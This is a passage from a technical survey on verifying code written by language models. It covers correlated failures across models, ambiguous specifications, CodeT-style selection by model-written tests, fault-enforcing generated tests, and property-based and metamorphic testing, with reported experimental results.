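With a single model, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. They can be rarer than that if the programs come from two different models. If the models have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both fail is E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] plus the covariance of the two functions, which is negative if one model tends to succeed where the other fails. Littlewood and Miller (1989) developed this theory for teams that have to use different methods, and Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that such forced diversity could in principle make joint failures rarer than independence predicts.

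Nogueira and colleagues tested what each kind of variety contributes. In this table, "mixed" means the five programs were generated with at least two different models, languages or prompt styles.

| What varies | Effectiveness, all five the same | Effectiveness, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore matters most, while rewording the prompt makes little difference. The choice of models also matters. Five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effectiveness of 0.69, the highest of any pair of models.

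To measure failure correlation, the researchers compared pairs of programs. If two programs fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests, independence predicts *FᵢFⱼ*/*T* shared failures. Their score is the observed number of shared failures minus this prediction, divided by the standard deviation. Over all pairs, the score averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Even the least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80 on ordinary inputs. Mixing models brought failures closer to independence, but no pair showed the negative correlation that the theory allows.

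A less correlated group isn't necessarily more reliable. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97 by voting, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so adding other agents to a group of Codex programs could only have made the group less reliable. A user who knows which model is best for the task should probably take its program and use the others to look for disagreements. But the user needs an oracle or a benchmark that resembles the task to know which model is best.

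Changing the language did little in the agents' experiment either, since a wrong idea about circles can lead to the same error in Pascal and in Rust. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs with the same fault can fail on different inputs. For one problem about connected regions on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing those programs would at least have shown that something was wrong.

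These experiments did not include the strongest current models, which may make fewer mistakes of this kind. A lower error rate would not show how often their programs share the mistakes that remain.

### Ambiguous specifications

Suppose two shopkeepers each ask a model for a program that rounds prices to the nearest whole number. One wants 2.5 to become 3, and the other wants 2, under the convention that halves go to the nearest even number. Python's built-in `round` function follows that convention, so a model might well use `round` in every program it writes.

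Because the two requests are identical, the model draws its programs from the same distribution for both shopkeepers. Every quantity computed from the programs, including incoherence and the size of the largest group, therefore has the same distribution too, even though the programs are right for one shopkeeper and wrong for the other. A thousand more samples would show more precisely what the model tends to write, but not which shopkeeper is asking. Adding other models helps only if some of them interpret the request differently, and tests written by the same model are likely to repeat its interpretation.

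Human teams have the same difficulty. Bishop describes an experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor in which 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed nearly all of the coding errors but only two of the specification faults, so specification faults made up ten of the 18 that remained.

In another reactor project, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, testing found no design errors, and all seven faults came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. The teams had often interpreted these gaps differently, so five of the faults appeared in only one version, where comparing versions could expose them. Repeated samples from one model may vary less, since Richter and Papadakis found a tendency to settle on one wrong reading.

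Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Boeing weighed the same risk when it decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

The specification for the anti-missile program still contains an ambiguity that went unnoticed in 1986. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment and believed that it caused none of the shared faults. Ron and colleagues found that two of its conditions allow programmers to compare either an angle or its complement with a threshold. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree in borderline cases because the required comparison function has limited precision.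 Some of the programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference solution used the other, so the experiment counted their borderline answers as failures, although they would have been correct if the reference had used the same method.

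## Tests that the model writes for its own code

Comparing programs shows which behaviour a model produces most often, but not whether that behaviour is right. A user can also ask the model for test cases and run the program on them. These tests look like HumanEval's hand-written ones, but nobody has checked their expected outputs, which usually come from the same model as the program.

### CodeT

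*CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used model-written tests to choose among many programs. The method samples 100 programs for each HumanEval task. In separate requests, it gives the model the same description without its examples, followed by the start of an assertion to complete. It makes 100 of these requests per task and keeps up to five test cases from each answer, for a maximum of 500 tests.

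CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and CodeT returns a program from the highest-scoring group. The paper's example has three programs for squaring a number and five tests. Two programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The third program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its group scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the first two programs, although the third passes more tests.

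Suppose the first two programs square the number and the third doubles it. Test 1 requires 9 for the input 3. Tests 2 and 3 require 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, which both squaring and doubling satisfy. Tests 4 and 5 are mistaken and require 2 for 1 and 6 for 3. Doubling passes four tests and squaring only three, but squaring scores higher because two programs do it, with 2 × 3 = 6 against 1 × 4 = 4. If the model had written one more doubling program, doubling would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and CodeT would have returned a wrong program.

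Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model for the given task, and that wrong programs are diverse enough that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. Separate requests make the samples statistically independent. But if the model usually misreads a task, most of the programs and tests will contain the same misreading, and the method will choose a wrong group.

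With code-davinci-002, a Codex model, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved with one program from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the tasks, so CodeT achieved about 42% of the gain possible from always picking a correct program when there was one. AlphaCode's grouping, which needs no expected outputs, raised the share to 55.1%, so the expected outputs seem to have added more than the grouping did. On the much harder competition problems in CodeContests, CodeT raised the share solved only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

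The quality of the tests made a large difference. CodeGen solved 29.7% of the HumanEval tasks with a single program and 36.7% when CodeT used CodeGen's own tests. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for CodeGen's programs, the figure rose to 47.7%.

CodeT can choose a correct program even when wrong programs pass more tests. One HumanEval task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. An older Codex model wrote 61 correct programs and 30 wrong ones that also accept numbers equal to the threshold. The correct programs passed 218 tests and the wrong ones passed 226, but CodeT chose a correct program because there were about twice as many of them.

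On another task, CodeT ranked incorrect programs above correct ones because there were more of them. The task is to sort a list in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Four programs added up every value in the list instead of only the first and last. For [1, 1, 2], they get 4 instead of 3, so they sort the list in descending order instead of ascending. These programs passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 3 × 158 = 474. In all, this model wrote a correct program that was not in CodeT's top group for 53 tasks.

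### Predicting the expected output

CodeT still helps with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose among 20 programs that the model wrote for each of a set of easy LiveCodeBench tasks. Accuracy rose from 33.9% for a random program to 54.2%. *DUET* mainly studies how to predict the expected outputs. GPT-4 Turbo predicted the right output for 65.8% of the problems in a LiveCodeBench test, and taking the most common of ten predictions raised this to 74.2%.

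The model can also write a program for the task and use that program's output as the expected one. This avoids slips in the model's reasoning about a particular input, and with voting it was right 75.5% of the time. But when Han and colleagues used expected outputs from generated programs to choose among programs, accuracy on the easy tasks was 48.6%, below CodeT's 54.2%. They argue that if most programs are correct, tests based on their outputs have few errors to find, and if most are wrong, the tests are wrong too. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when they added predictions that the model made by working through an outline of the algorithm in words.

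Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, measured how many model-written tests are valid, counting a test as valid if it passes on the benchmark's reference solution. They used LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written Python tasks, and a hard subset of BigCodeBench. In their method, ConVerTest, the model first writes only the input and the function call for each test. The model then completes each test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. Finally, a filter compares the tests with programs that the model wrote and checked for the same task. The table gives the percentage of valid tests at each stage.

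| Model and benchmark | Whole test at once | Input first | Most common completion | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 62 | 70 | 76 | 91 |
| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench | 61 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBench | 35 | 45 | 51 | 90 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54 | 60 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 70 | 74 | 77 | 84 |
| Gemma 12B, LBPP | 38 | 45 | 53 | 84 |

These rates are too low to require that a program pass every test. If each of ten tests is valid with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all ten are valid only 2.8% of the time, and a correct program will usually fail at least one. With probability 0.91, all ten are valid 39% of the time. Invalid tests probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the real figures somewhat higher. CodeT avoids the problem by ranking programs instead of requiring them to pass every test.

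Graduate students sorted 100 of the invalid tests by cause. The most common problem, at 28%, was that the test imposed a requirement missing from the description. For example, a test might require a function to sort a list in place when the description asks only for a sorted list. Another 19% used a library function incorrectly, 15% misunderstood the logic of the task, and 12% got an edge case wrong. In a further 12%, the description was vague or incomplete, so a test could follow a fair reading of it and still count as invalid because the reference solution followed another. The rest used forbidden inputs or the wrong output format.

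ConVerTest's filter is responsible for much of the improvement in the table. It groups programs as CodeT does, but scores each group as the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs. It then treats a program from the best group as a temporary reference and discards every test that this program fails. The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests.

The surviving tests cannot be used to judge the reference program, however, because the filter kept only tests that it passes. If that program is wrong, the filter throws out the tests that would have exposed its errors and keeps any whose expected outputs contain the same errors. The tests may still help check a different program, such as one that a person writes later.

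### Tests that inherit faults

Many tools show the model the finished program and ask it to write tests. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% of the surveyed approaches for generating oracles with language models include the program under test in the request, and only 30% include a specification. Tests based on the program can repeat its faults. This weakness is greater in older test generators such as EvoSuite, which run the program and record its outputs as the expected ones, so any fault already in the program becomes part of the tests.

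A language model could in principle do better, because it can infer from names and comments what the code is meant to do. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this with four models on code from 24 Java projects, including some code with deliberately inserted faults. The models' assertions mostly described what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do. The models performed up to 15.4% better with the developers' test and variable names than with EvoSuite's automatic ones, presumably because meaningful names give clues about the intended behaviour.

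*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used faults that models had made themselves. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding any that failed more than half. Tests written independently of the code detected 25% of these programs, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Prompting the model to reason step by step appeared to make no difference.

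Even the better detection rate helps a user little. If a program has a 90% chance of being correct and the tests never raise a false alarm, passing tests that detect 25% of wrong programs raises that chance to 92.3%, and passing tests that detect 14% raises it to 91.3%. The team deliberately chose wrong programs that were hard to detect, so the rates for ordinary errors are probably higher.

Some systems already hide the code from the agent that writes the tests. In Specine, which Tian and Chen (2026) describe in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, one agent writes the program and another writes tests from the description alone. If the program fails any test, Specine treats the failure as a misreading of the description and tries to correct that misreading. Tian and Chen acknowledge that some of the tests are wrong, so Specine will sometimes try to correct a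 program that was right.

A model shown faulty code can still write tests that reject it. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took developers' tests for 36 real bugs in Java projects, removed the assertions, and asked two older models to write new ones. When the request included the whole faulty class, 53.64% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. About 17% failed on both versions, so they rejected the buggy code but didn't specify the correct behaviour. Going by the published averages, only about 5% compiled and passed on the buggy version. But the developers had already chosen inputs that trigger the bugs, and a model that has to choose its own inputs may never reach the fault.

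In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted small faults into the code of 145 pull requests from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept the faults that each project's own tests missed but that a model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote new tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

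Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of these tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. In an example from SciPy, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

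The procedure accounts for part of this imbalance. As in existing tools, the model had several attempts to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The results include fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last attempt, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report such failures as possible faults in the code. Their percentages come from artificial faults and one small model, but the same rule about which tests to keep would apply to a stronger model.

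Tests that enforce a fault can also stay in a project for a long time. At the end of the history that the team studied, 83% to 91% of them still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixes the fault will see one of these tests fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

### Programs that pass their own tests

The simplest way to use model-written tests is to accept a program if it passes the tests that came with it. Some developers use this rule to select programs for training. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) compared the rule's verdicts with those of the HumanEval+ test suite. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, wrote four programs for each of 64 tasks, in two sets of 32. The researchers asked the models for at least three test cases with each program. To be accepted, a program also needed tests containing three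 distinct assertions that call the function.

Of the 512 answers, 504 had a usable format. The table adds up the results for both models and both sets of tasks.

| | Passed HumanEval+ | Failed HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rule | 346 | 24 |
| Rejected by the rule | 111 | 23 |

If we take the HumanEval+ verdict as correct, the rule rejected 49% of the incorrect programs and 24% of the correct ones. This raised the share of correct programs from 90.7% before the check to 93.5% among those accepted. The 49% figure is very rough, since only 47 programs failed HumanEval+ and many of those were attempts at the same few tasks.

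Most of the false alarms came from the tests or the way they were run. In the first set of tasks, 54 correct programs failed their own tests. Usami and colleagues replaced each program with the reference solution, and 53 of the 54 still failed. In 23 of the 54 cases, the tests were written to import the program from a module that didn't exist, because the request hadn't included a name for it. Supplying the missing module in both sets of tasks reduced the number of correct programs rejected from 111 to 77 and let through one more program that failed HumanEval+.

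In another 29 cases, an assertion failed. One involved a function that adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For "woArBld", the correct answer is 131, which is 65 for A plus 66 for B. The model's test required 213, which includes 82 for a capital R, but the r in the string is lower case.

Some of the accepted programs that failed HumanEval+ were based on the same interpretation of the task as their tests. Task 151 involves adding up the squares of odd integers, and one program counted decimal numbers such as 3.0 as integers. Its tests did too, requiring 10 for the list [1.0, 3.0], but the reference solution is stricter and excludes such numbers.

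Not all of the 24 programs are clearly wrong, though. Seven of them were for task 91, which asks how many sentences in a text start with the word "I". When the whole text is "I", these programs return 1, which many readers would consider correct, while the reference returns 0.

### Giving the test writer the specification

A test writer who has only a description must guess any behaviour it leaves open. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much supplying the missing information helps. They wrote small Python tasks, each with a short request, called a ticket, and a specification of about five rules. The model that wrote the program saw only the ticket.

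One task is to limit a number to a range. The specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the ticket omits this case. A typical program computed `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns 10 instead of raising an error when the number is 5, the lower limit is 10 and the upper limit is 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests, and the two main conditions differed only in its prompt. In the baseline condition, Sonnet received the ticket and was told to include invalid inputs, error conditions and edge cases. In the other, it received the ticket and the rules and was told to write one test per rule. Both prompts specified the same number of tests. Sonnet then repaired the program in response to failed tests. The final program counted as correct if it passed a separate hand-written test suite that no model saw.

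Three Claude models wrote programs for the eight main tasks. Of the final programs, 62% were correct under the baseline and 100% were correct when the test writer had the rules, even though the baseline had two rounds of repair and the version with rules had one. The gain was 38 points with the Claude models, 28 points when GPT-5.3-codex did all the work on a slightly larger set of tasks, and 19 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

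Haeri and Ghelichi varied the prompt to find out which part of it mattered, and counted how many of 30 faulty programs the tests caught.

| The test writer sees | Instruction | Caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Write thorough tests | 0 |
| Ticket | Write twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket | Break the task into behaviours and test each | 2 |
| Ticket | Include invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
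| Ticket and specification as a paragraph | Write thorough tests | 27 |
| Ticket and specification as rules | Write one test per rule | 30 |

With a plan, the tests caught only two of the faulty programs, while with the specification as plain prose they caught 27. The specification's content therefore mattered much more than its division into rules. But this gap overstates the specification's importance, because the specification included rules about invalid inputs and the request for a plan did not mention them. Without any specification, tests written with a general instruction to include invalid inputs and edge cases caught 18. A property-based generator, which checks general rules on random inputs, caught 28 from the ticket alone, though two of its 15 sets of checks also rejected the reference solution.

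The 30 faulty programs are also similar to one another. They are six attempts at each of five tasks, and nearly all of them lack a check for invalid input. Haeri and Ghelichi therefore count each task once in their main statistical test. The rules improved final correctness on nine of the 18 tasks and made no difference on the other nine. If the rules had no effect, a result this one-sided would occur about one time in 500.

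The experiment's false-alarm figures come from three other tasks. Without the rules, the tests rejected correct code in 33% of the checks, and with the rules they never did. All of the false alarms came from one mistake, which the test writer made in all three of its attempts at one task. That task was to convert a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name, and the tests required an error for zero, where the reference solution returns an empty string. Since zero is not a positive integer, EvalPlus would probably have discarded that input before running any program on it.

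False alarms matter more when a system uses the tests to repair programs. In one task, the program must write a duration as text and leave out units that are zero, so an hour should appear as "1h". When the test writer didn't have that rule, it required "1h 0m 0s", and repair pushed the programs towards this wrong format. None of them ended up correct, whereas all of them did when the test writer had the rules.

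The size of the effect also seems to depend on details of the set-up. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test-writing step through a different service, with the same model and the same 30 faulty programs. This time the baseline prompt caught all 30, so the gap between it and the rules shrank from 12 programs to none. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the test writer, the baseline caught half and the rules caught all of them. The rules never lowered detection in these repetitions.

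The rules also kept faults in the code from weakening the tests. Haeri and Ghelichi used 24 faulty programs, of which the baseline tests caught seven when the test writer had not seen the code and none when it had. With the rules, the tests caught all 24 in both cases.

Giving the test writer rules did not help on HumanEval+. Five models wrote 360 programs for 24 of its tasks, and 22 of the programs were wrong. Tests written with the rules caught 13 of the wrong programs, compared with 14 for tests written without them. Here the rules only restated the benchmark's own descriptions, so they gave the test writer little new information, and most of the errors were in the program's logic. The rules did not reduce false alarms either. For the three Claude models combined, the tests rejected 38 of 202 correct programs with or without the rules.

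In the main experiment, people wrote the rules, so the user already has much of an oracle and the model only turns it into test cases. A user with such rules could also give them to the model that writes the program. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from the specification, the number of faulty programs caught fell from 30 to six.

Sonnet also wrote the rules itself from the ticket. With a plain request, most of its rules restated the ticket, and the tests based on them caught 47% of the faulty programs and rejected no correct ones. When Sonnet was asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught every faulty program but also rejected a third of the correct ones. For a task that converts Roman numerals to numbers, Sonnet invented a rule against lower-case letters, so its tests rejected programs that accepted "iv". The people who wrote the original specification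 had decided to allow lower case. A user who hasn't written such a rule could still settle the question by confirming or rejecting the test for "iv", as a later section explains.

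## Checking general properties instead of exact answers

When a model writes tests for its own code, it often gets the expected outputs wrong. A user can instead check properties that must hold whatever the right answer is. For example, a program should not crash on a valid input, and every correct program for task 58 returns a sorted list. In Howden's terms, these checks are necessity oracles, so they can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

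### Crashes, hangs and memory errors

A user applies an implicit oracle by running the program on many inputs and watching for a crash, an uncaught error or a run that doesn't finish. A C program can read past the end of an array without crashing, so testers often add a sanitizer, which checks each memory access and stops the program at the first illegal one. Other tools inspect the code without running it. A type checker reports operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a word, and scanners like SpotBugs look for known bug patterns.

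Models' errors on small tasks rarely cause crashes or timeouts. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, found 24 wrong programs among GPT-4's answers to the 164 HumanEval tasks, and all the errors they observed were wrong outputs. Crashes and timeouts account for more of the failures on harder problems. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, report that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 64.4% of LiveCodeBench and gave wrong answers on 25.3%. The remaining 10% or so were crashes and timeouts, which made up under a third of all failures.

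The pattern is similar in established software. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported 180 bugs in ten widely used programs, of which only 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. But tools that look only for crashes can find bugs that other tests miss. In 12 hours, one such tool crashed two C compilers in 23 different ways, while the study's property tests produced four crashes, none of them among the 23.

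Implicit oracles can also raise false alarms. A program that rejects an invalid input with an error may be doing what its user wants, and even the reference solution for task 58 stops with an error on some lists that mix numbers and words. A time limit can't distinguish an endless loop from a slow program.

### Properties and relations for task 58

In property-based testing, the user states a property and writes a generator that produces valid inputs. A tool then runs the program on many generated inputs and checks the property each time. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis is the usual tool for Python. When Hypothesis finds a violation, it shrinks the input to a simpler one that still fails. If pre(*x*) means that *x* is a valid input, and *P* is the property, the test looks for counterexamples to

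∀x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for two inputs. For example, the Unix scheduler cron should run a job marked `@weekly` at the same times as one marked `0 0 * * 0`, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct times. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 paper by Chen and colleagues.

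The table shows the results of five checks on task 58, with [6, 8, 1] as both input lists. The ChatGPT program returns [8, 1, 6] for this input, and the second program always returns an empty list.

| Check | ChatGPT program | Always-empty program |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two lists does not change the output | passes | passes |
| Every element of the output is in both lists | passes | passes |
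| The output is sorted | fails | passes |
| Adding 2 to every number in both lists adds 2 to every number in the output | fails | passes |
| Every element common to both lists is in the output | passes | fails |

Swapping the lists, probably the first relation that comes to mind, does not expose this fault. The program sorts the common elements before its last line turns them into a set, so whole numbers come out in the same wrong order whichever list comes first. Adding 2 to every number does expose the fault, because the result should be [10, 3, 8] but the program returns [8, 10, 3]. Adding 1 would have missed it, because each of these three numbers moves to the next slot of the set and their order stays the same.

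How well the method works depends on which property the user chooses, and an obvious property may be too weak alone. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that drops repeated elements. Its output is always sorted, so the user must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input, including repeats. For task 58, the second, third and fifth checks, together with a ban on repeats, allow only one output for each input, so they form a complete postcondition, which the next section covers.

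The generator matters as much as the property. Suppose it fills each list with ten different numbers chosen at random from the first million. The two lists will share two or more numbers only about once in 250 million pairs, so in nearly every test the correct output will have at most one element, and a list that short is always sorted. Drawing the numbers from 0 to 20 would expose the fault much sooner.

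### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some tasks, checking an answer completely takes much less work than finding one. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of programs that do such checking, often called result checkers. A result checker decides whether a program's output for one input is correct. It may make random choices and run the program on other inputs, as long as its chance of error is small.

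If a program splits a number into prime factors, the checker tests that each factor is prime and that their product is the original number. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a fast check for matrix multiplication. To test whether *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*, the checker picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. This takes about *n*² steps, whereas ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing with all of 20 independent vectors is below one in a million.

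A user can run such a checker every time the program runs, and trust each output that passes even if the program is wrong on other inputs. But many tasks have no simple checker. A full check for task 58 is about as long as a solution. Similarly, confirming that a route through a network exists is easy, but confirming that it is the shortest is harder.

He, Chen and colleagues tested whether checking is also easier for a model. The DeepSeek model they used solved 63 of 100 LiveCodeBench problems and wrote a check that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones for 87. The difference was largest on the 34 hard problems, where it solved 11 and wrote a working check for 26.

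### Using properties to repair programs

The Property-Generated Solver, a system by He, Chen and colleagues, uses such checks to repair code. One model writes a program. Another derives five properties from the task description, turns them into assertions and writes 64 test inputs. If an assertion fails, the system sends the first model the violated property and the shortest input that violates it, and asks for a corrected program. It repeats this up to five times.

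Before any repair, adding the assertions cut the share of LiveCodeBench tasks with a wrong answer from 25.3% to 12.6%. The assertions therefore caught about half of the programs that would otherwise have returned a wrong answer without warning. The share of tasks that passed stayed at 64.4%, so the assertions seem to have caused few false alarms.

That low false-alarm rate depended on a small oracle, the few public test cases that come with LiveCodeBench tasks. The system discards any property that contradicts them. In a breakdown of the system's gains, adding unfiltered properties raised the share of solved tasks by 1.3 percentage points, and filtering them raised it by another 3.1. A user without trusted examples could not filter properties this way.

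Repair raised the share of solved tasks from 64.4% to 76.5%. The best other repair method in the comparison reached 73.6%, so properties account for only a small part of the improvement. The model writing the properties can be much weaker than the one writing the code. Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 31.8% of the tasks by itself, but its properties helped the DeepSeek model reach 74.9%.

### How many bugs model-written properties find

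Jing and colleagues inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and asked models to find them by writing property tests from the documentation. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests missed and that random inputs would rarely trigger. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed once the bug was removed. Depending on the model, the average share of bugs found per problem ranged from 42.1% to 83.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, slightly fewer than the older Sonnet 4.6.

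When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 only for a failing test, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39.3% of the bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, it found about 81%, even though they gave it no advice on what kinds of property to look for.

Property tests also failed for different reasons than ordinary tests. In a sample of failures with ordinary tests, 59% had a wrong expected value. With property tests, 62% of the sampled failures came from the inputs. In half of these, the input generator used too narrow a range, and in the other half it discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. Properties removed much of the difficulty with expected outputs, but the models still had to choose good inputs.

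*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property tests with ordinary tests on 16 of HumanEval's faulty reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, including the one in `valid_date`, and together they caught 13. The property tests ran a Fibonacci function on larger inputs and revealed that it was too slow. For a function that depends on whether a number is prime, they used only positive numbers and missed a fault at zero and below, which the ordinary tests caught.

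### Changing the task instead of the input

Metamorphic relations are hard to find for an arbitrary program, so Wang and Zhu's method, metamorphic prompt testing, applies one to the model itself. If two descriptions mean the same thing, the programs written from them should behave the same way. GPT-4 paraphrases the task description several times and writes a program for each version. A fuzzer then produces 20 inputs, and the method rejects the program written from the original description if more than half of the others differ from it on at least one input.

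The table gives the results for the 24 wrong and 140 correct programs that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval.

| Variant | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Same description five times | 58.3% | 7.1% |
| Five paraphrases, reject on any difference | 83.3% | 22.1% |

The main version accepted 134 programs, of which 128 were correct, raising the share of correct programs from 85.4% to 95.5%. Most of the benefit came from comparing several programs, since paraphrasing the description caught only four more wrong programs than repeating it. "Correct" here means that a program passed HumanEval's own tests. EvalPlus found that about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed those tests was wrong, so some of the 12 rejected programs counted as false alarms may have been wrong too.

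Some paraphrases changed the task. One task was to remove "all elements that occur more than once", which turns [1, 2, 3, 2] into [1, 3]. GPT-4 reworded this as eliminating "any repeating integers", which many readers would take to mean keeping one copy of each. Other paraphrases were so close to the original that the model repeated its mistake.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* tested a variant that translates the description into Chinese and found little improvement over ordinary voting. Asking for a program that inverts the task worked better. If the task is to square a whole number, the inverse program should return both −2 and 2 for the input 4. The system checks that the original input is one of these numbers and that squaring each of them gives 4. A program that doubled its input would return −4 for −2, and the inverse program would have no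 answer for −4.

Programs that agreed with an inverse in this way were correct about 16 percentage points more often than those accepted by the best competing check. The two programs usually need different algorithms, so they are less likely to share a mistake, but the model sometimes lost this benefit by using its own solution to the original task to solve the inverse. The check failed most often because the model couldn't solve the inverse, which left a correct program unconfirmed. Some tasks are also hard to invert. Task 58 asks for the common elements of two lists, and infinitely many pairs of lists give the same answer.

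### Properties that nobody asked for

A violated property shows that a program is wrong only if the task requires that property. People also misjudge which properties a task requires. As an example of a metamorphic relation, Wang and Zhu suggest that moving a destination closer should shorten the route that a navigation app finds. But a house just across a river may be a longer drive than one farther away on the near side. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) observes that people usually guess such relations or extract them from existing material, so their validity is uncertain. Optimization is a rare exception because many of its relations can be proved. For example, adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable result.

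Model-written property tests sometimes enforce requirements that aren't in the specification. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the two sets of property tests that rejected a reference solution both required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII". The specification prohibits invalid characters but doesn't prohibit repeating a valid one, and the reference solution converts "IIII", a form used on many clock faces, to 4.

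Suppose 90% of programs are correct, the false-alarm rate is 2/15 (the share of sets that rejected the reference), and the detection rate is 28/30 (the share of faulty programs caught). Then 99.2% of the accepted programs would be correct, but so would 56% of the rejected ones. A system that automatically repaired every rejected program would therefore change correct code more than half the time. The detection rate is probably too high, because nearly all of the faults were missing checks for invalid input, which random testing reaches easily.

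Invalid properties still seem to be less common than invalid expected outputs. Tanaka and colleagues had to remove 7 of 146 property tests (5%) and 48 of 468 ordinary tests (10%) before measuring detection. The invalid property tests affected five of the 16 tasks and the invalid ordinary tests affected 12, so a user who required every test to pass could have rejected correct programs on those tasks.

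Such errors can occur even when the starting tests are correct. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) had models use metamorphic relations to turn a benchmark's trusted test cases into new ones. With the best of four models, 85% of the new tests agreed with the reference solutions on one benchmark and 93% on another.

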